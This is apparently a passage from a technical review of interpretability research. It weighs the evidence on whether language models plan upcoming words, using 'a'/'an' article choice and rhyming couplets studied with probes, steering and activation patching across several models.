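A model might also learn which article goes with each noun as thousands of separate facts. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested this in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier to tell from a word's input vector whether the word follows "a" or "an", using only words whose spelling matches their sound. The classifier was also right about nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university". It needed only a single direction in the vectors, and after Kim and Lee removed that direction, a new classifier did no better than chance.

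They next created 500 artificial words, each a random vector resembling those of real words, and varied only the component along this direction. They put the artificial words into a Chinese sentence and had the models translate it into English after the opening "I saw". As the component changed, the models switched from "a" to "an". No model had ever seen these words with an article, so memorised pairs can't explain the switch. The preference for "a" at one end of the range was stronger than the preference for "an" at the other, which is another sign that "a" is the default.

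But the artificial word was already in the prompt, so the model did not have to anticipate it. To study anticipation, Kim and Lee took real sentences and trained a linear map from the activation where the model chooses the article to the activation on the article itself, where the model predicts the following word. They used the map to carry the sound direction back to the earlier position, then replaced the activation's component along that direction with the average value for the other article. They repeated the experiment with a much larger model and with French and Italian models, because articles in those languages also depend on the sound of the next word (French "le" or "la" becomes "l'", and Italian "un" becomes "uno").

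| Model | Coming word among the map's top five | Same test at random tokens | Articles switched by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three English models, 1–3 billion parameters | about 90% at peak | much lower | 84–90% at peak |
| Llama-3.3-70B, English | 81.8% | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| Lucie-7B, French | 94.8% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| Minerva-7B, Italian | 91.4% | 36.9% | 66.3% |

The coming word is clearly decodable before the article in all these models. Kim and Lee kept only sentences in which the model's top predictions matched both the article and the next word. This selection favours predictable phrases and probably raises the scores.

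The steering results are weaker evidence of planning than their size suggests. Kim and Lee measured whether the article changed but not whether the following noun changed too, so they did not test the first criterion. The steering also worked only in the last few layers. In Llama it reached 86.1% at layer 78 of 80, and the French and Italian figures come from the final layer, after which only a rescaling and the unembedding remain. An intervention at the final layer can only change the article's score directly. They did not run a test with other features frozen, so a direct effect on the article's score remains a serious rival explanation for their results.

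### Steering from the end of a question

Maar and colleagues intervened earlier and looked at both the article and the noun. They chose 20 nouns and paired each that takes "an" with one of the same kind that takes "a", such as "eye" with "heart". Each noun had questions that strongly suggest it, and each pair had neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" They then built a steering vector from the average difference between questions about the two nouns and added it at a single token near the end of the question.

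In all 23 models, steering towards a noun also made the matching article more likely. Steering usually worked best at the last word of the question, and in some models at the question mark. On the neutral questions, it changed the noun fairly well, especially in instruction-tuned models. On the suggestive questions, it restored only part of the target noun's normal frequency. Maar and colleagues think that several positions carry the answer in those cases, so changing one isn't enough.

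Maar and colleagues tested far more models than Hanna and Ameisen did and found effects in models with only 1 billion parameters. This is compatible with the zero recall of "an" in the smallest Qwen3 models, because recall counts only the top prediction, while Maar and colleagues measured changes in how often each article appeared. They had also selected questions that small models could answer.

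The evidence on the second criterion is weaker because the two nouns in every pair take different articles. A vector that turns "eye" into "heart" may therefore also contain a separate signal for "a", so it could change the article and the noun through two unrelated representations. Steering between two nouns that take the same article would help test for this, because the article should then stay the same.

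Maar and colleagues addressed a related problem in a small test on Gemma3 27B, using questions such as how many keys are left when 4 out of 7 are lost. They steered at the question mark to change the answer from 3 to 1, and the model sometimes wrote "is 1". The steering may have changed only the verb, and the model may then have picked a number to match. To check this, they added "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never wrote "1". Since the verb alone did not change the number, the steering must have affected the number in some other way.

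This is a good control, but the effect it supports was rare. Steering from 3 to 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of the outputs and "1" in 9.0%. On the question about the keys, it produced "is" 93% of the time, so if that was one of the ten test questions, it alone would account for nearly all of the verb's average. Steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of the outputs but never changed the number to 3, which the new verb was supposed to prepare for.

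## Does an earlier state cause the rhyme word?

Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance than "an accountant", where the noun comes right after the article. In the couplets that Ma and Rui collected, the rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the line break. Researchers test the first criterion by changing an activation near the end of the first line and checking how the second line ends. They need other tests to find out whether the words in between lead up to the rhyme.

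### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet, had it take its most probable token at every step, and traced the feature circuit back from "rabbit", the last word of its line about a starving rabbit. They expected to find that the model had improvised the line, with features for the rhyme sound and for the poem's meaning combining just before the last word to promote "rabbit".

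Important parts of the circuit are at the line break, before the first word of the second line. Features on "it", the last token of "grab it", activate features for rhymes with sounds like "it" and "eet". These activate features for two words that fit, "rabbit" and "habit", which then help to activate features that promote "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Haiku therefore seemed to have two candidates before it wrote any of that line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed or replaced these features at the line break, the probabilities for the last word changed strongly, as expected from the circuit.

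They also tested where the intervention had to take place. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features at each token in turn and injected a "green" feature they had found in another poem. Only the intervention at the line break affected the last word. The "green" feature responds to the word in many contexts, including misspellings, so it appears to be an ordinary word feature with no special link to rhyme.

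This comparison of positions is less informative than it looks because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so suppressing them elsewhere removed nothing. The intervention also used features for whole words rather than for the rhyme sound, so it can't show whether Haiku also uses the sound of "grab it" directly while generating the second line.

In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The result is more convincing because the new line doesn't rhyme. A model that chose its last word only by attending to "light" when the rhyme was due would not be expected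 to write "green". The 70% may include some near misses, since one of the successes shown for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

The injections show that the model's state at the line break can cause the next line to end in a specific word, but not how often Haiku represents such a word there without an injection. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, their transcoder may have lacked features for the planned word, or Haiku may not have planned one.

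*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) adds that the original report omits the strength of the steering and the probabilities without it. Both the model and the transcoder are proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic has checked the experiment from end to end. Other researchers have had to look for the same mechanism in open-weight models.

### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues wanted a method that works on many models, because training a transcoder like the one used on Haiku takes days on an expensive processor, even for a modest-sized model. They chose ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines from each family to build steering vectors and kept the other 20 for testing.

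They tested 20 ordered pairs of families. For each pair, they took the difference between the two families' average activations at one layer and one token near the end of the line, then multiplied it by 1.5 to get a steering vector.

Maar and colleagues added this vector at the same layer and position while the model read a test line from the first family, which still ended in a word like "wing". They then sampled 50 second lines for each test line and counted how many ended in a word from the second family.

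Without steering, larger models rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions. With steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct rhyme without it. The steered rate was much lower only in the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were already among the worst at rhyming. Maar and colleagues therefore call implicit planning "a universal mechanism".

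The effect is large for a change at one token, but the method is somewhat biased towards success because Maar and colleagues reported the layer and position where steering worked best for each model and pair of families.

Jacopin reran the method on three of the models and found that the steering vectors differed greatly in length, from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. He argues that using the same multiplier of 1.5 for every model therefore makes them hard to compare. The difference in length makes this objection look stronger than it is, because activations also differ in size between models, so a longer vector does not necessarily push harder. But he also found that the vectors made Llama 3.2 3B rhyme less often and Gemma 2 2B more often, even after he matched the size of the push.

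### When steering changes only what the model looks up

The main problem with the 23-model result is where the intervention worked. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers, but steering at the line break had little effect in most of them.

Suppose a first line ends in "brick" and the model relies on late lookup, retrieving the sound of that word only when the rhyme is due. Steering the activation on "brick" towards "-ain" changes the sound the model retrieves, so it writes "rain" without having planned to.

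Late lookup can therefore explain any successful intervention at the last word. In some of Ma and Rui's examples, replacing the activation on that word worked even in the first few layers of the network. In one, they replaced "fright" with "fear" at layer 1, and the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". An activation that early contains little more than the word itself, so the swap is close to editing the prompt.

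To separate late lookup from a stored rhyme, researchers can compare two positions. Let $w$ be the last word of the first line, $b$ the line break after it, and $r$ the position where the model chooses the rhyme. Information can reach $r$ by two routes:

$$w \to r \qquad\text{or}\qquad w \to b \to r$$

A change at $w$ affects both routes. A change at $b$ affects only the route through the line break, because information cannot flow back from $b$ to $w$. The two mechanisms therefore predict different results:

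| How the model finds the rhyme | Effect of changing the last word | Effect of changing only the line break |
|---|---|---|
| It reads the last word when the rhyme is due | The rhyme changes | The rhyme stays the same |
| It stores the rhyme at the line break | The rhyme changes, if the change happens before the line break reads the word | The rhyme changes |

A model can also use both routes, in which case a change at the line break has a weaker effect. Even if the change has no effect, the model could still plan by reading the first line's last word at the start of the second line and choosing a rhyme there. Ma and Rui replaced the activations on each of the second line's opening words, one at a time, and never produced the other rhyme. A plan at any single one of those positions is therefore unlikely, but a plan could still be spread over several words or form later in the line.

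### How Qwen3 finds its rhymes

Hanna and Ameisen found late lookup in the Qwen3 models by tracing feature circuits. They had the 32-billion-parameter model write 985 first lines on 43 topics and had models of different sizes continue them. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a shared vowel counted as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page". The researchers then traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model back from the last word.

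One of the couplets was "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". In the larger models, the circuit for such a couplet works in four steps:

1. The model starts the second line with little sign of planning.
2. As the line nears its end, features that typically respond two to four tokens before a line break become active.
3. These features make attention heads look back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the end of a line of verse.
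4. The heads bring over the features for "-ayed", which stay active until the model writes a word with that sound.

Several interventions support this account. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for an approaching line end by five near the start of the line, and most models rhymed more than two tokens early. Some outputs contained several rhymes in a row, such as "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they pushed the same features strongly in the opposite direction, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly, although the text stayed fluent. Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line had a similar effect.

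They also tested the attention step on its own. They picked the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line depended most on the approaching line end, and redirected that attention to the start of the prompt. The models again rhymed much less often, though the drop was smaller than when they changed the features. Because the intervention altered so little else, this result is good evidence that the models retrieve the rhyme sound through attention. Other heads probably contribute too.

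Hanna and Ameisen nevertheless conclude from a steering experiment that the larger models plan forward. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original rhyme features by -3 and set another couplet's rhyme features to seven times their usual values. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% counting shared vowels. This is a moderate success given how often the models rhyme without steering. The method for finding rhyme features also missed many of them, partly because Qwen3 often represents the vowel and the final consonant separately.

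However, the experiment changed the same features that the circuit retrieves near the end of the second line, so late lookup would produce the same 40%. If a rhyme sound counts as a planned concept, the experiment satisfies the first criterion, because a representation of "-ayed" causes a later "-ayed" word. But the model also needs that representation to register how the first line ended, so the criterion alone doesn't distinguish representing a sound it has just read from planning to write that sound.

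### What the line break contains

Ma and Rui ran the position test on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the couplets, and the models completed the second lines. Ma and Rui began with the linear probes at the line break, which predict the last word the model will write in the second line.

Similar probes, trained as a control on ordinary text from The Pile, a large public collection, predicted the token one, two or more places ahead. Their accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from word frequency. The rhyme probes did far better at about the same distance, so the activations contain more information about the rhyme word than they usually do about a word that far ahead.

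This control deals with word frequency, but a rhyme word also has to match a word already in the prompt. Anyone who knows the first line ends in "fright" can guess "night" or "light", so a text-only baseline that saw that line would be a better comparison.

Ma and Rui also compared the line break with the first token of the second line. Both positions can attend to the whole first line, so a difference between them suggests that the model gathers rhyme information specifically at the line break. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy across the layers rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters and clear only in larger ones. But Ma and Rui point out that the line break may attend to the rhyme word without any later computation using that information.

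### Only one model used the line break

Ma and Rui tested whether the model uses an earlier state to choose the rhyme word. They took five pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran one line of each pair with activations copied from the other and sampled 20 completions per pair. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the last word of the other first line when they replaced the activations at every layer at a single position.

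| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
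| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Replacing the activation at the last word affected the rhyme in every model except the smallest Qwen3, but replacing it at the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the line-break activation hardly affected the rhyme, even though probes could read the rhyme there.

Replacing one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B shows at which layers the information moves. In the early layers, changing the last word redirects the rhyme and changing the line break has no effect. Around layer 30, changing the last word loses most of its effect and changing the line break begins to redirect the rhyme. Changing the line break works best at layer 33, where 63% of the lines take on the other rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), with rates for individual pairs ranging from 40% to 90%. By that depth, the model seems to get the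 rhyme from the line break and no longer from the last word.

Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads, two in layer 30 and three in layer 28. At the line break, three of the five put at least 95% of their attention on the last word. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. Replacing all five produced the other rhyme in 46% of lines.

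A stricter test isolated the route from the last word through these heads:

1. Run the original line with only the activation on its last word replaced, and record what the five heads then add at the line break.
2. Run the original line again without that replacement, but insert the recorded outputs at the line break.

This produced the other rhyme in 57% of lines, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did the MLP layers at the line break, so the transfer depends on attention. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only five pairs of lines, but the contrast with the other models is too large to be sampling noise.

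A patch can also make a model use a route that it normally ignores. Ma and Rui raise this possibility themselves, and an experiment by Maar and colleagues partly addresses it. They blocked Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model still rhymed well when they blocked only one, but did poorly when they blocked both. With only the last word blocked, the rhyme information must have reached the second line some other way, most likely through the line break. Because the experiment inserted nothing from another run, this suggests that the line break normally holds usable rhyme information. Gemma3 27B can also rhyme without attending to the line break, presumably by attending to the last word directly.

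### Why "universal" and "only one" can both be true

Maar and colleagues claim that all models with at least 1 billion parameters plan, whereas Ma and Rui find a causally active site at the line break in only one of 14 models. The two claims rest on interventions at different positions. Maar and colleagues measure success at whichever position works best, which for most models is the last word. Ma and Rui also succeed at the last word in nearly all their models, but they don't take this as evidence of a plan.

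The two sets of measurements agree well. When Maar and colleagues steered at the line break, they saw a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2. When they repeated their own comparison using steering vectors in the largest model of each family, Gemma 3 27B was again the only one to respond at the line break. It used the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases when they steered between layers 30 and 40.

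The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to call an effect at the last word. Maar and colleagues could reply that the last word may hold a plan as well as a sound, since a model might choose "trick" while still processing "brick". They also found that steering there changed the words before the rhyme, which late lookup at the end of the line wouldn't explain. But the rhyme rates alone can't distinguish choosing the rhyme word early from late lookup, because both predict that steering at the last word will work.

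Model size doesn't fully explain which models use the line break. Gemma2 9B does, while the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B don't. Ma and Rui leave open whether the architecture or the training of Gemma-3-27B accounts for the difference.

In Gemma2 9B, both routes seem to operate together. Maar and colleagues steered the model at the line break and found two attention heads that transmit much of the effect. In four couplets, giving only these two heads their steered outputs recovered 59% to 93% of the change in the model's preference between two continuations. The heads attend to both the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, so the rhyme information is available from the start, but they contribute much to the prediction only at certain points, usually late in the line.

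### The line break in small models

Jacopin looked for the Haiku mechanism in four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The poems in his earlier experiment stopped just before the rhyme, but these prompts ended at the line break after the third line, so the model had to write the whole fourth line. He steered at that line break and sampled 8,640 lines across all conditions.

In Gemma 2 2B, steering usually changed the first word of the line and left the rhyme word at the end as it was. Injecting "around" made it the first word in 703 out of 720 cases. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about" in the third line. In Haiku, the injected word usually appeared at the end of the line instead.

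When Jacopin excluded every line that contained the injected word, "around", 0 lines had the new rhyme with steering and 17 had it without. The original count was 38 with steering and 21 without, but it included lines that only repeated "around" or ended in it. Jacopin chose the stricter count after seeing the data, though the original count also gave no clear evidence of a redirected rhyme.

Jacopin's choice of features may explain part of the contrast with Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a completed rhyme. Jacopin had no comparable tool for the transcoders he used, so he searched for features whose output vectors promote rhyming words. Such features may mean something like "write this word now". If so, the failure to redirect the rhyme could be due to the features he found, even if the model has a plan.

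He therefore ran a test that needs no features. He took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the entire activation at the line break, in every layer, from one poem to the other. Gemma 2 2B switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference small enough to be chance. The test could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The copied activations differed between the poems, so they contained some information about the last word, but the model did not measurably use it to choose the rhyme.

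This agrees with the near-zero rates that Ma and Rui found in the smaller Gemma-3 models. Jacopin could run the swap only on Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems. He calls the result a boundary condition rather than a refutation, since Haiku is much larger than any model he tested.

### A stored sound or a chosen word

Even if the line break holds the rhyme, it may not hold a specific word. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B read from the last word of the first line, and Ma and Rui count any word with the other rhyme as a success. The line break could hold a copy of the sound "-ear" while the model chooses between "appear" and "near" only at the end of the second line, which would be late lookup from a different position.

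Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma2 9B that fits this description. It responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not to the line break after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. This suggests that the model stores the sound where it will be useful rather than just carrying it along after every such word. The feature also has a causal effect, since steering at the line break with the difference between its vector and one for "-eep" turned an "-eep" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to "-ight" words but not to the line break after them, which is consistent with the failure of steering there.

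To find out whether a model has chosen a word, researchers need to make it switch between two words that rhyme with each other. In the Haiku experiment, suppressing "rabbit" made the model write "habit" instead. Both words rhyme with "grab it", so a stored sound can't explain the change. This is stronger evidence for a planned word than any of the rhyme rates in open models, although it comes from a single couplet.

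Maar and colleagues tried a similar switch between "light" and "night". They collected first lines that led a model to one of the two words at least 80% of the time. Only a handful of lines met this threshold, and they used these to build steering vectors for the line break. They had the models complete "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Steering changed the probability of a particular word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, much less than steering between rhyme families could.

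The larger effect in Gemma3 27B could mean that the line break carries some information about a specific word. But first lines that lead to "night" probably mention darkness or sleep more often than lines that lead to "light", so the vector may also have carried a topic. A topic stored at the line break could make "night" more likely at the end of the next line even if the model selected the word only at that point.

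## Do the words before the rhyme prepare for it?

A model's state at the end of one line can determine the rhyme in the next line without affecting any of the words in between. The second criterion requires an effect on those words too. This is harder to test, because a change in wording is easy to see but doesn't show that the new words favour the new rhyme. When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, "like a starving rabbit" became "a powerful habit". "Like a starving" favours "rabbit" because the next word is likely to be an animal, but "a powerful" could be followed by "urge" or "force" just as easily as by "habit".

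If the new words prepare for the new rhyme, they should make it more likely than the original words would, all else being equal. This effect is hard to isolate because the first line and the steering can also produce the rhyme, whatever words come between. The simplest measures only detect that the line has changed.

### How soon the wording changes

Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens a steered line shares with the original before the two first differ. For example, "Hope flickers where the shadows laid" and a steered line beginning "Hope flickers in" would share two words. To account for normal variation, they also sampled lines at a temperature of 1.0, drawing each token according to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one. In the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, steering changed the wording no sooner than sampling did. In the models with 8 and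 14 billion, steering changed it sooner, even when the steered model always took its most likely token.

The rhyme features therefore influence the larger models' wording before the end of the line. But the count ignores every word after the first difference. The comparison with sampling also doesn't control for the strength of the intervention, which multiplied some features by seven. An equally strong intervention on features unrelated to rhyme might change the wording just as early.

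An early change in a line can be misleading evidence that the words prepare for the rhyme. When Jacopin injected "around" at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, nearly every line began with that word, but the rhyme was not redirected. Such a line usually shares no tokens with the original, which is the strongest possible result on this measure. The injection also didn't break the lines. The share that repeated a word three or more times rose only from 2.6% to 3.5%, though the average length fell from 7.4 words to 6.1.

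Copying the line-break activations from another poem had a similar but much weaker effect. The model began 33 of 1,260 lines with the last word of the other poem's third line, compared with 4 lines without copying, and the rhyme again did not measurably change.

### Shifts in next-token probabilities

Once two lines diverge, many of their later differences simply follow from the first one. Maar and colleagues avoid this by running the model twice on the same unsteered couplet, once with steering and once without, and comparing its predictions at each token of the second line. They record whether the most likely next token differs, and whether the two distributions are far apart by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

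$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ without steering and $Q(w)$ its probability with steering. The paper counts a divergence above 1 as high. With natural logarithms, a token that was certain without steering would have to fall below 37% with steering to exceed that threshold.

In one couplet, steering Gemma3 27B from an "-ee" rhyme towards "-ight" changed the top prediction after "Now", the first word of the second line, from "it" to "all", but the two distributions were still similar. Their divergence exceeded 1 at a later comma. Across the 23 models, larger and instruction-tuned models generally had more affected positions. The base versions of Gemma 2 had unusually high divergence without higher scores on the other measures, so the threshold may not be comparable across models.

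These measures can show that steering affects predictions in the middle of a line, but they count any change, whether or not it helps the rhyme. They also include the rhyme word itself, so in a nine-token line, a changed prediction for that word alone would give a score of 11%. Steering could also raise the probability of "light" throughout the line, which would alter every distribution without preparing for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues did see suitable rhyme words appear before the line would naturally end. Among couplets where the models rhymed reliably, an earlier first change was not necessarily associated with better rhyming.

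### Regenerating the last word without the first line

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words of a line favour its rhyme on their own, by having the model fill in the last word without the first line. If the first line ended in "brick", for example, the model might be given only "And stood for years, enduring every", and they would count how often it added an "-ick" word. Let $R_{ab}$ be the share of lines written for rhyme family $a$ that end in family $b$ when the model fills in the last word. Because some words will rhyme by chance, the test compares the average of $R_{aa}$ with a chance rate, the average of $R_{ab}$ for $a \neq b$.

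All the models scored above chance. Maar and colleagues then repeated the test on steered lines, such as one the model wrote after "wing" while steered towards "-ight". The models restored the new rhyme about as often as they had restored the original rhyme in unsteered lines. In Gemma3 27B, the rates also matched closely within individual rhyme families. Steering had therefore changed the rest of the line in a way that favoured the new rhyme.

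This is much better evidence of preparation than a change in wording, but the subject of a poem can also predict its rhyme. Suppose the first line describes a dark forest and ends in "night". A second line about the moon makes "light" and "bright" likely even if the rhyme had no effect on the words before it. The chance rate doesn't correct for this, because it comes from rhyme families whose first lines may have other subjects.

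A better control would use first lines that differ only in their last word. Ma and Rui have such a pair, in which a woman wanders home alone "into the dark" or "into the night". If the words before the rhyme in the second line prepare for it, they should favour "-ight" more strongly after "night" than after "dark". The control would be imperfect because the two words could still suggest slightly different scenes.

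The steered lines partly address the problem, since a first line about a bird's wing gives the model no particular reason to write about darkness. But a steering vector is an average difference between two sets of lines, so it can encode a subject as well as a sound. Maar and colleagues balanced their training lines to limit repetition. Where they replaced a family's lines completely, they aimed for 17 different rhyme words with five lines each. Even so, some rhyme words, such as "night", "light" and "bright", have related meanings.

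In an experiment without steering, Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line or to the line break. Its regeneration scores were lower than when it could attend to both. The model could still attend to the rest of the first line, so the subject of that text alone can't explain the highest scores. However, blocking a word like "night" removes its meaning along with its sound.

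Stock phrases create a different ambiguity. One steered line from Gemma2 9B ended in "day and night", and anyone who reads "day and" can supply the last word. If a representation of "night" caused the model to write "day and", the model was preparing for the rhyme. But it could also have written "day and" because the line was about burdens that never lift, and then reached the rhyme by luck. The regeneration score would be the same in both cases.

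A model can also score above chance without most of its lines preparing for their rhymes. In samples from Gemma2 9B, the unsteered model followed "reddish brick" with "And stood for years, a testament to stick". When steered towards "-ore", it wrote "And stood for years, a testament to yore". The words before the rhyme are identical, and they suit "yore" better than "stick". Maar and colleagues chose these samples to illustrate another way of building steering vectors, so the samples don't show how often this happens.

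### Completing both versions of the line

Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and have the model supply the last word of both the original and the steered second line. The model completes both lines once with steering and once without. They count the new rhyme when steering is on and the original rhyme when it is off.

In the couplet about the bird's wing, steering changes the words before the rhyme from "Soaring above where true joy will" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden". The original words need a verb next, so "light" fits badly there even if steering makes it more likely. The steered words suit "light" but leave few good choices that rhyme with "wing".

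The percentages in the next table are invented. They show the results the test would give if the words before the rhyme prepared for it, and if they didn't.

| How the model completes the line | Preparation: original words | Preparation: steered words | No preparation: original words | No preparation: steered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With steering, share ending in the new rhyme | 20% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
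| Without steering, share ending in the original rhyme | 80% | 30% | 60% | 60% |

If the words before the rhyme prepare for it, each rhyme will be more common after the words written for it; otherwise, the wording will make no difference. The first line and the steering are the same within each row, so neither can explain a difference in how often a rhyme follows the old and new words.

In the real experiment, the steered Qwen3 models reached the new rhyme about equally often after the original words and after the steered words, as in the invented case without preparation. Without steering, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original words, but only about 60% of the time after the steered words. This difference looks like preparation.

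However, Hanna and Ameisen point out that their choice of examples inflated the figure of nearly 100%, because they kept only couplets in which the model rhymed successfully. If a model always picks its most likely token, giving it its own words back will produce the same last word, whether or not those words prepared for it. A fairer comparison would give the model a differently worded line that it had written without steering. If it then reached the original rhyme about 60% of the time, the original words would no longer appear to have an advantage.

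As the 60% figure shows, the model could usually return to the first rhyme even after words it had written while steered towards another, so those words can't have restricted the ending very much. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed a slight trend towards preparation, in that the steered words helped the new rhyme a little and hindered the original one.

The test might miss some preparation, because steering produced the new rhyme in only about 40% of lines even in the larger models. In the other lines, the words before the rhyme may not have prepared for any rhyme. Keeping only the successful lines would not solve this, because it would inflate the score for the steered words, just as selecting couplets inflated the score for the original ones.

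The result fits the late lookup that Hanna and Ameisen found in these models. If a model retrieves the rhyme sound near the end of the line, it has already written most of the words that could prepare for it. One completion from the 32-billion-parameter model reads as if this had happened. After a first line ending in "breath", the model wrote "Shadows conspire as the night takes its death", although "takes its" is more naturally followed by "toll". The 14-billion-parameter model ended the same couplet with "the darkness of death", which fits much better.

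### Steering towards single words in prose

A few of the couplet circuits in the 14-billion-parameter model contained features that promote one word shortly before it appears, such as a feature that promotes "night" just before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen considered these features the best candidates for short-range planning and tested them outside poetry, in children's stories.

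For each model, they took the ten words with the most features of this kind. They set the features to three, five or seven times their original activation while the model continued story fragments of 5 to 15 tokens. An output passed if it met three conditions:

- It contained the target word, which a program checked.
- It was coherent up to that word. Claude judged this and agreed with the researchers on 80% of 100 test outputs, mostly erring by missing incoherent text.
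- The model had adapted the preceding words to the target. The researchers judged this by hand, after discarding any outputs that matched the unsteered text up to the target.

Larger models wrote the target word and adapted the context more often, but they were no more coherent. Even the best model, with 14 billion parameters, met all three conditions in only 10% of its outputs.

This figure combines several kinds of failure:

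$$\text{share passing} = p(\text{word}) \times p(\text{coherent} \mid \text{word}) \times p(\text{adapted} \mid \text{coherent, word})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the outputs contain the word, half of those are coherent, and 40% of the coherent ones show adaptation. Only 10% of all outputs would then be coherent and show adaptation. Steering too strongly can make a model force the target word into an unsuitable sentence or write nothing but that word, so the 10% partly reflects how well the steering works. It also doesn't estimate how often models prepare for a word in ordinary writing, because the experiment artificially activated features that occur in only a small minority of couplets.

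When the models did adapt, they changed only a few words, such as writing "her own" when steered towards "own". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the features promote short stock phrases ending in the target, though they call their uncertainty "rather high". Promoting a phrase could meet the second criterion if the representation of "night" causes the model to write "in the" and then "night". But the feature could also affect the score of "in" only directly. Hanna and Ameisen checked for this with articles by freezing the other features, but they did not do so in the prose experiment.

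### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

Maar and colleagues traced how steering changes a word in the middle of a line. They steered the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B at the line break in layer 27, then looked for points around the middle of the second line where the predictions changed sharply. For instance, after "And stood for years, enduring", the unsteered model predicted "every trick", and the model steered towards "-ain" predicted "sun and rain". The predictions already differ at "every" and "sun", which come one and two words before their rhyme words.

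They then ran the model without steering but replaced the outputs of two attention heads (head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31) with the outputs those heads had produced with steering. The table shows the score of the steered continuation's first token minus the score of the original's, so a positive number means the steered continuation's token scored higher.

| First line ends in | Steered and original continuations | No steering | Two heads only | Full steering | Effect recovered |
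|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | "sun and rain" / "every trick" | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| pain | "quite sick" / "in vain" | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| wing | "bathed in golden light" / "where true joy will sing" | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| height | "the ages they sing" / "day and the night" | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

The last column is the change due to the two heads divided by the change due to full steering:

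$$\text{recovered} = \frac{s_{\text{heads}} - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{none}}}$$

For the first couplet, this is $7.21/8.08$, or 89%. In the last couplet, the heads moved the score towards the steered continuation but didn't reverse the model's preference. The MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then convert the information the heads bring over into predictions of particular words. Replacing the outputs of those MLPs recovered nearly all of the steering effect.

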